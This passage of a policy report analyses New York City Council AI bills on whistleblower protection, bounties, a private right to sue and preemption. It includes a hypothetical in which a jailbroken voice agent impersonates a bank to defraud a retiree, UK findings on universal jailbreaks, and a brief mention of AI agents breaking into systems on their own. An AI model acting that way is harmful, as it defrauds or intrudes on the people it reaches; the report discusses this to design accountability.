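The Brooklyn contractor's case depends on the words "substantial and specific". A warning based on a test in which the model produced dangerous instructions is about as specific as a warning can be. Coxon's central claim, that humanity will more likely than not lose control of AI on the current path, would be much harder to fit under that wording because it concerns the whole industry and a future harm that experts disagree about. A court might well decide that an employee fired for making that argument to her supervisor had no protection, even if she sincerely believed it.

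The San Francisco researcher may be unable to use Section 740 because they work outside New York. In *Hoffman v. Parade Publications* (2010), New York's highest court dismissed an age discrimination suit by a man in Atlanta whose employer had fired him by telephone from New York City. It held that he could not use the state's or the city's human rights law because he had not felt the effect of the firing in New York. Section 740 is a different law, but courts would probably read it similarly.

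The new city bill could easily have the same limit. Anthropic and OpenAI are based in San Francisco, so the bill might not protect most of the people whose warnings inspired it. It would still cover AI workers in New York, including those at Google's large office there. The Council could protect more workers by requiring every AI company with a city contract to promise not to retaliate against any employee, wherever that employee works.

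### The problem of telling the boss

Another weakness of Section 740 for AI workers is that an employee must make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the company a reasonable chance to correct the problem before going to a public body. Exceptions include cases where there is an imminent and serious danger, where the employee reasonably expects the company to destroy evidence, or where the employee reasonably believes the supervisor already knows and will not act.

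Requiring employees to raise concerns internally first is sensible for ordinary problems, since the company can usually fix them fastest, but it makes anonymous reporting harder. An engineer who warns her manager will be the obvious suspect when an investigator calls a few days later. If she goes straight to the government, the company may never identify her, but if it does, its lawyers can argue that she skipped a required step and that no exception applied.

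This conflict already affects the state's portal for AI workers, which Attorney General Letitia James publicized on September 17, 2026. The Albany newsletter *Capitol Confidential* described the state as actively soliciting complaints (Clark, 2026, *New York wants AI whistleblowers to reach out*). Anyone with inside knowledge can report anonymously through the portal. According to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026), James's office can act on tips about weak data security, privacy violations, hacking and fraud, and, from January 1, 2027, violations of the RAISE Act.

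The portal therefore opened three and a half months before the state could enforce its main AI safety law. Early tips could still expose violations of older laws or help investigators decide where to look in January. James's new enforcement unit could help follow up on these tips. Compliance Week's *New York AG launches AI enforcement unit* (2026) describes the unit's purpose as protecting New Yorkers' safety and privacy.

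Anonymity often protects workers better than a lawsuit, because a company can't punish someone it can't identify. But if only five people saw a test result, the company can guess who sent the complaint. Investigators may also find it harder to ask an anonymous source follow-up questions. The most useful addition the city bill could make to section 740 is probably protection for workers who report directly to a named city or state office, whether or not they told a supervisor first.

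Workers would still lack protection for speaking to the press or posting online, as Coxon did. The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive offers a compromise by protecting people who go public if they reported to the authorities and nothing was done in time, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public. The right-to-warn letter includes a similar request, and the Council could use the directive's test.

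### California's law and the federal bill

California enacted its frontier AI law, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. Unlike the final RAISE Act, it has a section on whistleblowers. Frontier developers may not punish covered employees for reporting a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, and may not use contracts to prevent such reports. To count as catastrophic, a risk must meet the same high thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage as in the RAISE Act.

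SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting system. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and must normally tell its officers and directors about reports every quarter. While the law was still a bill, Tech Policy Press' *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers* argued that an internal system creates an additional line of defense. Such a system could help a warning reach directors when a manager whose bonus depends on the release date might otherwise hold it back, but it helps less if the directors already know about the danger and have chosen to accept it.

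The law leaves out most workers. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* criticizes it for covering only frontier companies. Even at those companies, the law protects only "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Coxon worked on pretraining, so a company could have argued that he did not qualify. The Council should avoid copying this definition, because dangers are often noticed by employees whose job is not to look for them.

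SB 53 protects employees who report to the state attorney general, to federal authorities, or to managers or colleagues who can investigate the problem. It does not list reporters or the public, although Bloomberg Government also credits the law with stopping companies from using confidentiality agreements to keep employees from speaking publicly.

U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bipartisan AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees who report security flaws, violations of law or dangerous practices involving AI, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law*. A worker would complain to the Department of Labor and could sue in federal court if the department failed to act. More than 20 public interest groups endorsed the bill that June, citing retaliation and nondisclosure agreements.

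The federal bill would cover the San Francisco researcher because it would apply nationwide, but it is unlikely to pass in the current Congress. Congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an unofficial summary, shows no progress since the day Grassley introduced the bill, which will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it before then.

| | Section 740 | SB 53 | Federal bill | City bill |
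|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Employees, former employees and individual contractors | Frontier developers' employees who handle critical safety risks | Employees and others who report problems with AI | Employees and contractors |
| Does it cover legal but dangerous practices? | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific | Yes, if the danger is catastrophic | Yes | Apparently, if they threaten public safety |
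| Who may receive the report | Supervisors and public bodies | Managers, colleagues who can investigate, the state attorney general, federal authorities | Supervisors and federal authorities | Not reported |
| Gag agreements | Not specifically banned | Banned for protected reports | Workers cannot sign away their rights | Not reported |
| What a worker can win | Job, lost pay, legal fees, sometimes punitive damages | Court orders and legal fees | Job and double back pay | Not reported |

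Double back pay could make a large difference. Suppose an engineer who earns $200,000 a year is fired after making a report. She is out of work for nine months, then takes a job that pays $150,000, and wins her case two years after the firing. She lost $150,000 while unemployed and $62,500 over the next 15 months, or $212,500 in total. Section 740 would let her recover that amount, while the federal bill would give her $425,000. Neither might seem enough to her if she also lost a stock grant worth millions, so the Council should specify that lost pay includes equity.

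Some AI workers can already use other federal whistleblower programs. *Blowing the Whistle as an AI Employee*, by the law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, points to the SEC and Commodity Futures Trading Commission programs, which accept anonymous reports. These programs work best when a safety problem also involves fraud. For example, the SEC may have grounds to investigate a company that tells investors it tests every model for a month but actually tests for a week. If the company truthfully disclosed the one-week tests, the danger would be the same, but the SEC might have nothing to investigate.

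### Do these laws lead people to speak?

The evidence that legal protection leads to more reports is weaker than supporters might hope, and almost none of it concerns AI. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed about 17% of them. In 82% of cases with a named employee, that person reported being fired, quitting under pressure or losing important responsibilities.

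In 2002 Congress protected employees of listed companies from retaliation, but the researchers found no increase in the share of frauds that employees exposed. They had only a couple of years of data after the change, so they could have missed a slow effect. But the finding suggests that many employees did not trust the new protection, or decided that winning a lawsuit years later would not make up for a ruined career.

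Federal workers did become more likely to report waste or wrongdoing after Congress strengthened their protection. The Merit Systems Protection Board, an agency that hears their employment appeals, surveyed them before and after the change, in 1983 and 1992. Among those who had seen waste or wrongdoing, the share who reported it rose from about 30% to about half. Other things also changed in those nine years, so the law may explain only part of the increase. Among those who reported it, the share who said they had suffered reprisals also rose, from about a quarter to more than a third.

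Employees are apparently more willing to raise safety concerns when losing their job would hurt them less. The best evidence comes from *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (2021), by Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos, which examined what happened when American states made unemployment benefits more generous at different times. Employees filed more complaints about workplace safety afterward, even though whistleblower laws had not changed.

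Unemployment benefits arrive within weeks, while a lawsuit can take years, so the Council has reason to offer workers a faster remedy than court. DCWP already handles retaliation complaints under the city's sick-leave law and can order an employer to rehire a worker and pay lost wages. If the AI bill gave it the same power, a worker could get help without hiring a lawyer. The department's poor record with hiring software is a reason for caution, but retaliation complaints would be easier to handle because workers usually know when they have been fired.

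### Objections to stronger protection

Companies worry most that reports will reveal their trade secrets. A report on a dangerous model could describe how the company trained it, which would be valuable information to a competitor. The risk is small if the law protects only confidential reports to a government office. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 already gives immunity from liability to a person who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official solely to report a suspected violation of law.

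The immunity does not clearly cover reports of practices that are dangerous but legal. The Brooklyn contractor might keep her job under section 740 and still face a lawsuit over the technical details in her report. The Council cannot change federal law, but it could treat a lawsuit brought to punish a worker for a protected report as retaliation. It could also tell workers how to describe a danger with as few technical details as possible.

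Security is a harder problem because an employee who reports a new jailbreak may have to explain how it works, and one who reports that the company stores its model weights carelessly is describing how to steal them. A city office that collected such reports would become a target for hackers and foreign governments. The office should therefore accept an outline at first and have a few trained investigators examine the details on the company's premises. Whistleblowers do not need to send the weights themselves. A bill that protected workers only for disclosing information reasonably necessary to explain the danger would remove most of this risk.

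Some reports will be wrong, and a few will be dishonest. An employee who expects to be fired for poor work could file a safety complaint and then blame the dismissal on it. *Whistleblower Protection* (2020), by Lisa Mechtenberg, Gerd Muehlheusser and Andreas Roider, tested a version of this concern in a laboratory experiment. When protection was easy to get, participants made more false reports, and those playing prosecutors were less willing to act on reports. Students playing a game for small payments have less to lose than engineers do, but the experiment is a good reason to protect only employees whose belief is reasonable as well as honest.

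The law can also deal with suspicious timing. Under SB 53, an employee has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, with clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished the employee anyway. If a company put 30 names on a layoff list on Monday and one of those people filed a report on Tuesday, the dated list would probably be enough proof. If it added her name on Wednesday, it would need other evidence that it would have laid her off without the report.

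In real disputes, the reason for a firing is seldom so clear. OpenAI fired a researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in April 2024. He has said that one reason was a memo he shared with board members, which warned that the company's security was too weak to keep out foreign spies. OpenAI accused him of leaking information and denied that his concerns had led to the firing. Both explanations could be partly true. A good law would help a court resolve such a dispute by letting it order the company to hand over its emails and by specifying which side has to prove what.

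AlleyWatch raises the problem of duplication, noting that the attorney general's portal opened eight days before the Council unveiled its proposal to pay whistleblowers. This is a weak objection to protecting whistleblowers, because the portal does not protect anyone's job. Section 740 is a better example of duplication, because a city bill that only banned retaliation for good-faith safety reports would mostly repeat it and could confuse workers about which rules they have to follow.

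The Chamber's support is less surprising given that its members in New York already have to obey section 740, so a modest city version would add little to their obligations. Tomkowitz adds that protections should come through "clear, practical, and workable frameworks", which leaves him room to object to a stronger bill. The Chamber's support would face a real test if a bill banned gag agreements, let workers go straight to the government and covered warnings about risks that are serious but hard to specify. Each of those changes would give AI workers something they lack now. The Council should also state that the bill does not limit anyone's rights under section 740, so that a worker who doesn't qualify for the new protection can still rely on the old one.

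## Paying whistleblowers and letting residents sue

Intro 2605 would pay whistleblowers, whereas a ban on retaliation tries to leave them no worse off than if they had kept quiet. According to AlleyWatch, they would get a share of the fines the city recovers. A second bill, Intro 2600, would let individuals sue an AI company for harm done by someone who exploits its weak safeguards. Under both bills, private people would do some of the enforcement, since whistleblowers would bring information to the city and individuals could go to court without the city.

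### Who could collect a bounty

Gioino writes that the package would pay whistleblowers "who report violations", so a bounty would require a broken rule and a fine that the city collects. Jacob Coxon would not have been paid for his central warning, because it was about the direction of the whole industry, which breaks no city rule.

Most of the rules that could produce large fines do not exist yet. Fines under the RAISE Act go to the state, so the city would have nothing to share with a whistleblower who exposed a violation of that law alone. If the Council passed Intro 2605 but dropped the validation bill, whistleblowers might be left with a share of much smaller fines. The maximum first fine under the hiring-software law is $500, so a quarter share would be $125, assuming Intro 2605 covers that law.

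Press accounts leave out who counts as a whistleblower. Employees should, but it is less clear whether the city would also pay a customer, a rival company, an outside researcher who tests AI models, or an engineer who helped commit the violation. The SEC's whistleblower program pays outsiders as well as employees, and can reduce the award of anyone who took part in the wrongdoing. The Council should probably do the same, since the people who know most about a hidden violation have often worked on it.

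One advantage of a bounty over the protection bill is that New York can pay a researcher in San Francisco, even though it may be unable to stop a company from firing them.

It is also not known how an informant would claim the money. Under the SEC's system, a person submits a tip, and the agency investigates. If the agency wins a large enough penalty, it posts a notice, and the informant has 90 days to apply for an award. The city could use a simpler version, but it would still need a dated record of who reported what, because two employees might report the same violation a week apart.

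WNYC's *The NYC Council is tackling AI* describes the plan as a pilot and the nation's first incentive program for AI whistleblowers. The length of the pilot matters because bounty programs can take years to make their first award. Congress created the SEC program in 2010, and the first award came in 2012. A similar program for car safety, created in 2015, made its first award in 2021. A two-year pilot in New York could end before the city had paid anyone, and the Council might wrongly conclude that bounties do not work.

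State lawmakers have proposed rewarding whistleblowers in other fields. LegiPlex's *New York Assembly Bill A10853* (2026) summarizes a bill that would pay part of the penalties to people who provide original information about antitrust violations. The New York State Senate's *Government response to insider fraud and trading act* (2025) would create incentives and protections for people who report securities fraud.

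### What a bounty would be worth

The percentage of each fine that the bill would pay an informant has not been reported. At 25%, a share that other programs use, an informant would get $6,250 from a single $25,000 fine under the validation bill. A hundred such fines would total $2.5 million, with $625,000 going to the informant and the rest to the city. If every AI agent counts separately, as in Julie Menin's reading, a company could incur a hundred fines with one deployment.

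Employees at the leading labs risk much more than $6,250, which is a quarter of one fine. The New York Times reported in 2024 that Daniel Kokotajlo had risked OpenAI equity worth about $1.7 million. He would have needed a quarter of each of 272 fines to replace it. The Wall Street Journal reported at the end of 2025 that OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee, equal to a quarter of each of 240 fines.

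An employee would also have to consider the odds. For example, an engineer who sees a 10% chance that her company will identify and fire her, costing her $1.5 million in stock, has an expected loss of $150,000. If she also thinks the city has a 50% chance of collecting, her expected bounty is $3,125 for one fine and $312,500 for a hundred, so the money would be a reason to report only the larger case.

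If the city could reduce her chance of exposure to 1%, her expected loss would fall by $135,000, to $15,000. That reduction is far larger than the bounty on a single fine, so the Council should care at least as much about confidentiality as about the bounty percentage. The bounty would mean more to people with less to lose. For a contractor who earns $30 an hour, $6,250 is about five weeks' pay.

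Paying whistleblowers a share of fines also ties their award to the number of violations, regardless of the danger. An employee who reports that a company deployed 100 unvalidated AI agents to sort invoices could earn $625,000. One who reports a single unvalidated model that gives good instructions for making a nerve agent would earn $6,250. The Council could fix this by setting a minimum award for reports of severe danger, which the city could pay even when the fine is small.

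Whistleblowers could also earn more by waiting to report. If 10 unvalidated agents become 100 over the summer, an engineer who reports them in September would earn ten times as much as she would have in June. The SEC can reduce an award if a whistleblower unreasonably delayed reporting, and the city would need the same power.

### Filming idling trucks

New York already pays people to report idling trucks, through one of the country's best-known bounty programs. Trucks may not idle for more than three minutes, or one minute beside a school. Anyone can film a violation and send the video to the city's Department of Environmental Protection. Fines usually start at $350, and the person who filmed the truck gets 25%, or $87.50 of a $350 fine. If the department declines to pursue the case and that person takes it to the city's tribunal, the share rises to 50%.

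The program grew from a few thousand complaints a year to more than 80,000 in 2023. Some regulars have earned six figures from it, and trucking companies object that these people treat it as a job. Menin appears to favor stiffer enforcement, since intro.nyc lists her as the sponsor of Intro 11, a 2026 bill that would raise idling fines. It would also raise the bounties unless the complainants' percentage changed.

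This is good evidence that even a small bounty can produce a great many reports when reporting is easy and safe. The complainant needs a phone and a few minutes, the video proves nearly the whole case, and the truck's owner is a stranger who cannot fire the complainant. An AI engineer who reports her employer has to interpret internal documents, may have to explain them to investigators, and depends on the company for her living.

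A few AI violations could be as easy for residents to spot as idling trucks. If the city published a list of validated products, anybody could check subway advertisements against it and report products that weren't listed. If the city defined AI broadly, bounty hunters could send in thousands of reports about email programs and translation apps. Those reports would tell the city little about dangerous models and leave its staff less time for a report from an engineer. The simplest remedy is to pay only for information that the city could not have found in public.

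### Rewards for exposing fraud

The city's False Claims Act covers false requests or demands for the city's money (*New York City False Claims Act*, 2023). An informant submits a proposed complaint to the city's lawyers, who decide whether to bring the case. If they do, the informant gets between 10% and 25% of what the city recovers. A company found liable can owe three times the city's losses.

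This law may already offer some AI workers more than Intro 2605 would. If a vendor sold the city a worthless chatbot for $500,000 and knowingly lied about having tested it, the vendor could owe $1.5 million, and the employee who exposed the lie would get between $150,000 and $375,000. But the law protects the city's money. It would not cover an equally dangerous chatbot that the vendor sold only to private customers, or one that it described truthfully.

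The SEC pays much larger sums. Its program gives informants 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. A company would need more than 40 fines of $25,000 to pass that threshold. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2024, the SEC paid $255 million to 47 people, an average of about $5.4 million each, bringing the program's total to more than $2.2 billion paid to 444 people. Informants can stay anonymous by reporting through a lawyer, which would suit an engineer on a small team.

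With both financial fraud and hidden AI danger, insiders hold the evidence and the employer has a strong reason to suppress it. However, the SEC can apply decades of law on what companies must tell investors, while a city official told that a model "seems deceptive" would have no comparable rules to apply.

The federal program for car safety is the closest match. In 2016, Kim Gwang-ho, an engineer at Hyundai in South Korea, told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration that the company was mishandling recalls of defective engines. Hyundai fired him. In 2020, Hyundai and its affiliate Kia agreed to penalties, and in 2021 the agency paid him more than $24 million. Like many AI whistleblowers, Kim was a technical employee worried about the public's safety, and he worked far from the government that rewarded him. But the law already required carmakers to report safety defects and recall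 cars, and the penalties were thousands of times larger than $25,000.

| Program | Informant's share | Who brings the case | Resemblance to AI safety reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idling trucks | 25%, or 50% if the complainant brings the case | The city or the complainant | Low: the evidence is public and the reporter risks little |
| City False Claims Act | 10% to 25% if the city brings the case | Usually the city | Moderate: insiders hold the evidence, but only the city's money counts |
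| SEC | 10% to 30% of penalties in cases above $1 million | The SEC | Moderate: hidden wrongdoing and high stakes for the informant, but well-developed rules |
| Car safety | 10% to 30% of penalties in cases above $1 million | The federal government | High: engineers report technical dangers to the public |
| Intro 2605 | Not reported | Apparently the city | |

### Do bounties work?

Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales found no increase in employee reports of fraud after the 2002 protection law, but they found that employees exposed a much larger share of frauds where rewards were often available. In health care, employees can often claim rewards under the federal False Claims Act because the government pays for so much treatment. Employees exposed 41% of health care frauds, compared with 14% in industries where such rewards were rarely available. Rewards may not explain the whole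 gap, because health care differs from other industries in many ways, including how closely the government tracks its bills.

Bounties also seem to deter wrongdoing. In *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022), Philip Berger and Heemin Lee studied the SEC program's effect on two groups of companies. Some already faced whistleblower suits under state law because public pension funds owned their shares. Compared with them, the newly exposed companies became 12% to 22% less likely to commit accounting fraud. In *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?* (2023), Jetson Leder-Luis compared Medicare spending after successful whistleblower cases with estimates of what it would have been without them. He found that settlements of $1.9 billion led to savings of nearly $19 billion.

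These studies are encouraging, but they all concern money. Leder-Luis could measure the fall in doctors' bills after a settlement. Nobody has a comparable measure of how many dangerous AI deployments have been prevented, and a pilot in New York would probably be too small to produce one. The potential payments in fraud cases were also often in the millions.

A small payment could even be worse than none. For *The Incentives Matrix* (2010), Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel surveyed more than 2,000 employees using different scenarios and rewards. They found that money could be unnecessary or counterproductive when people already thought the misconduct was seriously wrong. An engineer who believes a model could kill people may not want colleagues to think she reported it for $6,250.

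*Motivating Whistleblowers* (2020), by Jeffrey Butler, Danila Serra and Giancarlo Spagnolo, describes a laboratory experiment with contrary results. Participants decided whether to report a manager whose rule-breaking hurt others. Rewards made them substantially more likely to report and did little to weaken their concern for what others thought. The evidence on small bounties is therefore mixed. The city could reduce the risk by letting informants decline the money or give it to charity.

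### Will people file frivolous claims?

Some people will certainly submit bad tips. In the 2024 fiscal year, the SEC received about 25,000 tips, a record, and two people sent more than 14,000 of them. That is an extreme example of what the Chamber of Commerce fears, but even a large number of bad tips can be manageable. Staff can set aside thousands of messages from the same two people, and the companies named in them may never hear about them. The SEC can also bar people who repeatedly file frivolous award applications.

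Weak cases cost the accused more if they reach court. Dyck and his coauthors found no sign that frivolous suits were more common in health care, where the rewards were highest. But their sample included only large companies whose frauds were serious enough to become public, so the finding doesn't rule out many minor complaints against small firms.

Intro 2605 as described should produce fewer frivolous lawsuits than the federal False Claims Act, because the informant would apparently have no right to sue. An informant would earn nothing from a false tip unless the city imposed a fine based on it and the fine survived any appeal. False tips would mainly waste the city's time. Some would probably come from employees who want protection from dismissal as well as money.

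The Chamber's preference for "collaborative compliance" raises a different concern, that a bounty will encourage employees to go to the government before the company can fix a problem. According to several of the SEC's annual reports, about three quarters or more of the insiders who won awards had first raised the issue internally. This covers only successful claimants, but it suggests that money does not usually lead insiders to bypass the company. The city could also preserve an employee's place in line for a bounty while she gives the company a short time to respond.

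### A jailbreak case under Intro 2600

According to AlleyWatch, Intro 2600 would let individuals sue an AI company when a third party exploits the company's failure to maintain reasonable safeguards and causes foreseeable harm. The following hypothetical case shows what a resident would have to prove.

In March, a researcher tells a company that a jailbreak makes its voice agent impersonate a bank, then publishes the method in April. The company does nothing. In June, a criminal uses the jailbroken agent to call a retired teacher in Queens and persuade her to transfer $40,000. The police cannot find the criminal, so she sues the company.

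**Duty.** The teacher must first show that the company owed her a duty of care. She was not its customer, and courts are reluctant to make one party responsible for another's crimes. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that gun manufacturers owed people shot with illegally obtained handguns no duty of care in marketing and distributing their guns. Without a new law, an AI company would make a similar argument. Intro 2600 would apparently create such a duty for AI companies, which may be its most important effect.

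The Council has created rights to sue over violence before. In 2000 it let survivors of gender-motivated violence sue the people who committed it, and in 2022 it extended liability to parties that participated, according to the New York City Council. Intro 2600 would go further, because an AI company could be liable even if it did not want the crime to happen. The violence law also shows the risk of imprecise wording. In 2025 a court held that the law did not cover some survivors' claims, and the Council had to pass another bill to help them.

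The teacher has a strong case on foreseeability because the company had three months' warning. New York courts have treated past crimes as a warning to landlords. In *Nallan v. Helmsley-Spear* (1980), a man shot in the lobby of a Manhattan office building could sue its owner after showing that people had reported 107 crimes there in the previous 21 months. A published jailbreak is arguably a clearer warning, since it describes how the next crime will work. If the criminal had invented the method that morning, the company could say it had no way to expect it, though the teacher might answer that every AI company knows people will look for new jailbreaks.

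She must also show that the missing safeguard caused her loss. This is difficult because she may not know which AI system called her, or whether the caller was an AI at all. The company would have logs, but a court would not order it to hand them over until she had enough evidence to begin a lawsuit.

Even with the logs, the company could argue that the criminal would have used another model or made the call himself. New York's highest court faced a similar problem in *Burgos v. Aqueduct Realty* (1998), where tenants had been attacked in buildings with broken locks. It held that a tenant did not have to identify the attacker but had to show that he was probably an intruder who came in through the negligently maintained entrance. By analogy, the teacher should have to show that the criminal probably used the jailbreak the company had failed to block. Requiring her to prove that no other model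 would have worked would make nearly every case impossible to win.

She lost $40,000, and a court could also award damages for distress if the bill allows it. Ordinary negligence law in New York often denies recovery to people who have no relationship with the defendant and suffer only financial losses, so the Council should specify whether "harm" includes stolen money. A lawyer who takes a third of the $40,000 would earn about $13,300 and might have to spend more than that on one technical expert. Unless the bill makes the losing company pay her legal fees, she may not find a lawyer even with a good case.

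As described, the bill has two large gaps. It gives individuals the right to sue, so a hospital or shoe store that a criminal attacked with a jailbroken agent might have no claim. It also requires that a third party exploit the weak safeguard. If an AI agent broke into the teacher's account on its own, as agents broke into computer systems in 2026, there might be no third party, and she might have to rely on older law. It would be strange for a company to be liable when a criminal misuses its agent but not when the agent causes the same harm by itself.

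### What counts as a reasonable safeguard

No company can block every jailbreak. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that it had found universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it tested. The time its experts needed to find one for biological misuse rose from about 10 minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. A rule that punished every successful jailbreak would make all AI companies liable, while a reasonableness test could distinguish between these two models.

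American courts often explain reasonableness with a formula from the judge Learned Hand. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a drifting barge, he wrote that a party is negligent if the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size:

*negligent if burden < probability × loss*

For example, the company might expect criminals to commit 50 frauds a year with the jailbreak, at an average loss of $40,000, for a total of $2 million. A filter would cost $300,000 a year, including the cost of blocking harmless requests by mistake. It would stop half of the frauds and prevent $1 million in losses, so leaving it out would be unreasonable. A stricter filter would cost another $5 million and prevent only another $800,000 in losses. The company could reasonably omit it, even though some people would still lose money.

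Companies rarely know these numbers so precisely, and the formula is hard to use for a very unlikely catastrophe. Courts would also look at more practical evidence:

- how long the company had known about the weakness
- what comparable companies were doing
- whether the company followed its own published safety promises
- how quickly it shut out the criminal once it noticed the abuse

Following a common practice is useful evidence but should not be a complete defense, because a whole industry can be careless. The same applies to validation under Intro 2602. If a validator approved the agent in January, its report would help the company explain why it thought the agent was safe, but would not excuse the company for ignoring a jailbreak it learned about in March.

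The developer of a downloadable model cannot fix a copy that a criminal already has, so a court could ask whether releasing the model was reasonable. That would give developers a reason to test, before release, how easily people can remove the safeguards. It could also make them stop publishing useful models, because the damage one bad user can do has no clear limit.

### The charge of speculative litigation

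Tomkowitz opposes both bills on behalf of the Chamber. He argues that the right to sue and the bounties may encourage "speculative litigation" and raise costs "without necessarily improving safety outcomes". He wants clear safety standards, cooperation between government and AI companies, and predictable enforcement instead.

The best example for his side is a 2008 Illinois law on biometric data such as fingerprints. It lets people collect $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one. In 2019 the state's highest court held that they could sue without showing any injury beyond the violation itself, and lawsuits multiplied. The restaurant chain White Castle estimated in one case that it could owe more than $17 billion for scanning the fingerprints of up to 9,500 workers without proper consent. In 2024 the legislature changed the law to let each person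 collect only once for repeated scans.

Intro 2600 appears much safer on this point because it requires actual harm. A lawyer could not collect thousands of dollars for every New Yorker who used a chatbot with a weak filter. The teacher would have to show her $40,000 loss and connect it to the jailbreak, and the cost of proving this would discourage most weak claims. The bill as described may even produce too few lawsuits. The Chamber's objection would be much stronger if the Council added fixed damages for people who suffered no loss.

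Companies can fairly complain that it is unclear which safeguards count as "reasonable." Those that have done nothing wrong may settle weak cases because a trial costs more, and a 14-person firm will feel that pressure more than Google. The city's 2021 biometric law addresses a similar problem by requiring customers to give a shop 30 days to post a missing notice before they sue. That grace period makes sense for paperwork but would be too long for a dangerous jailbreak. The Council could instead protect companies that fix a newly reported weakness within a few days.

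The reply to the Chamber is that a city agency cannot do this work alone. DCWP missed most of the potential violations in the hiring audits it reviewed, and AI models are harder to examine. Even with its larger budget and staff, the agency cannot learn what happens inside a California company unless someone tells it where to look.

Supporters of other consumer bills have made a similar argument. At a Council hearing summarized by Citizen Portal, legal aid and advocacy groups asked for a private right of action over unfair, deceptive or abusive business practices. Winston Berkman-Breen of the advocacy group Protect Borrowers said that federal enforcement had weakened, while New Yorkers' complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had risen 63% in 2025. The increase does not necessarily reflect more violations, but it adds to the work of the remaining investigators. The groups also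 wanted small firms to be able to sue, while small-business representatives asked for safeguards in how the city carried out the rules.

Relying on public officials can produce large settlements, but it can also leave a law unenforced for years. Only the state's attorney general can enforce Texas's biometric law, which is otherwise similar to Illinois's. In 2024, the attorney general won a $1.4 billion settlement from Meta, more than twice the $650 million that Facebook had paid to settle a private suit in Illinois. However, Texas passed its law in 2009 and did not bring its first case until 2022, and during those 13 years residents whose data had been misused could not sue under it themselves.

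The two New York bills would help with different parts of the problem. A bounty can bring a violation to the city's attention, but the city still has to investigate and collect the fine, and the informant would get nothing if DCWP ignored the tip. A lawsuit does not depend on the agency, but it usually comes after somebody has been hurt, and the victim often knows less than anyone else involved. EPIC reports that Menin and other Council members stressed holding AI companies accountable for harm instead of trusting them to regulate themselves. Intro 2600 would do that fairly directly for harms that one person can trace and a company can pay for. If only a few engineers have seen a danger, a well-designed bounty offers a better chance of stopping it in time.

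## Whether the city has the legal power to regulate AI products

If the validation bill became law, a company that opposed it could sue, arguing that state law displaces it, that it obstructs interstate commerce, or that it conflicts with federal law. The city's case looks fairly strong on state law and weaker on interstate commerce. The federal risk depends mostly on what Congress does next.

### Home rule

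New York's constitution lets local governments pass laws for the safety, health and well-being of the people and property within their borders, a power known as home rule. A local law must be consistent with the constitution and the state's general laws, and it can fail this test in two ways. In conflict preemption, the local law directly contradicts a state law. In field preemption, the state has taken over a whole subject, and local governments cannot regulate it even if companies could obey both sets of rules.

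Two older cases show what counts as a conflict with state law. In *Lansdown Entertainment v. Department of Consumer Affairs* (1989), the Court of Appeals, New York's highest court, struck down a city rule that made cabarets close at 4 a.m. State law gave customers until 4:30 to finish their drinks, so the city had banned something that the state specifically allowed. But in *Garcia v. Department of Health* (2018), the same court let the city require flu shots for young children in day care. Flu was not on the state's list of required vaccines, but the state had not barred cities from requiring others.

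### The building-emissions case

The best recent guide to field preemption is the New York Court of Appeals' *Glen Oaks Vil. Owners, Inc. v City of New York* (2025). In May 2019 the Council passed Local Law 97, which limits greenhouse gas emissions from large buildings. The goal is to cut citywide emissions from 2005 levels by at least 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2050. Two months later the state passed its Climate Act, which sets statewide targets. Owners of residential buildings sued, arguing that the state had taken over the regulation of greenhouse gases.

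A trial judge dismissed the case, and a mid-level appeals court revived it in 2024. In May 2025 all seven judges of the Court of Appeals sided with the city. They asked what the legislature had intended, and several facts persuaded them that it had left room for local rules:

- The Climate Act did not forbid local limits on emissions, and its findings encouraged other jurisdictions to adopt complementary measures.
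- A "savings clause" made clear that the act excused nobody from obeying other applicable local laws.
- Local governments had regulated air pollution for decades, and the legislature did not mention displacing Local Law 97, which already existed.
- The act set broad goals and left most of the methods to later study and regulation.

The owners pointed out that the legislature had announced a "comprehensive regulatory program". The judges did not think this was enough without some sign that the legislature wanted the same rules everywhere in the state.

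Columbia Law School's *New York Court of Appeals Greenlights New York City’s Building Performance Standards* (2025) calls Local Law 97 one of the country's most ambitious municipal climate policies. The school's climate law center had filed a brief supporting the city, so it was not neutral, but its description suggests that even a very demanding local law can survive a claim of field preemption.

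### Would state law displace the validation bill?

The state law closest to Intro 2602 is the RAISE Act, which covers developers of frontier models. The city's case would be weaker on several points than it was in *Glen Oaks*.

| What the judges considered | Climate Act and Local Law 97 | RAISE Act and Intro 2602 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the state law forbid local rules? | No | No |
| Does it preserve other legal duties? | Yes, and it names local laws | Yes, but it refers only to "other law" |
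| Does it encourage local action? | Yes | No |
| Which came first? | The city's law | The state's law |
| How long have cities regulated the subject? | Decades, for air pollution | Decades for consumer protection, a few years for AI |
| How detailed is the state law? | Broad targets | Specific duties, deadlines and fines, but only for frontier models |

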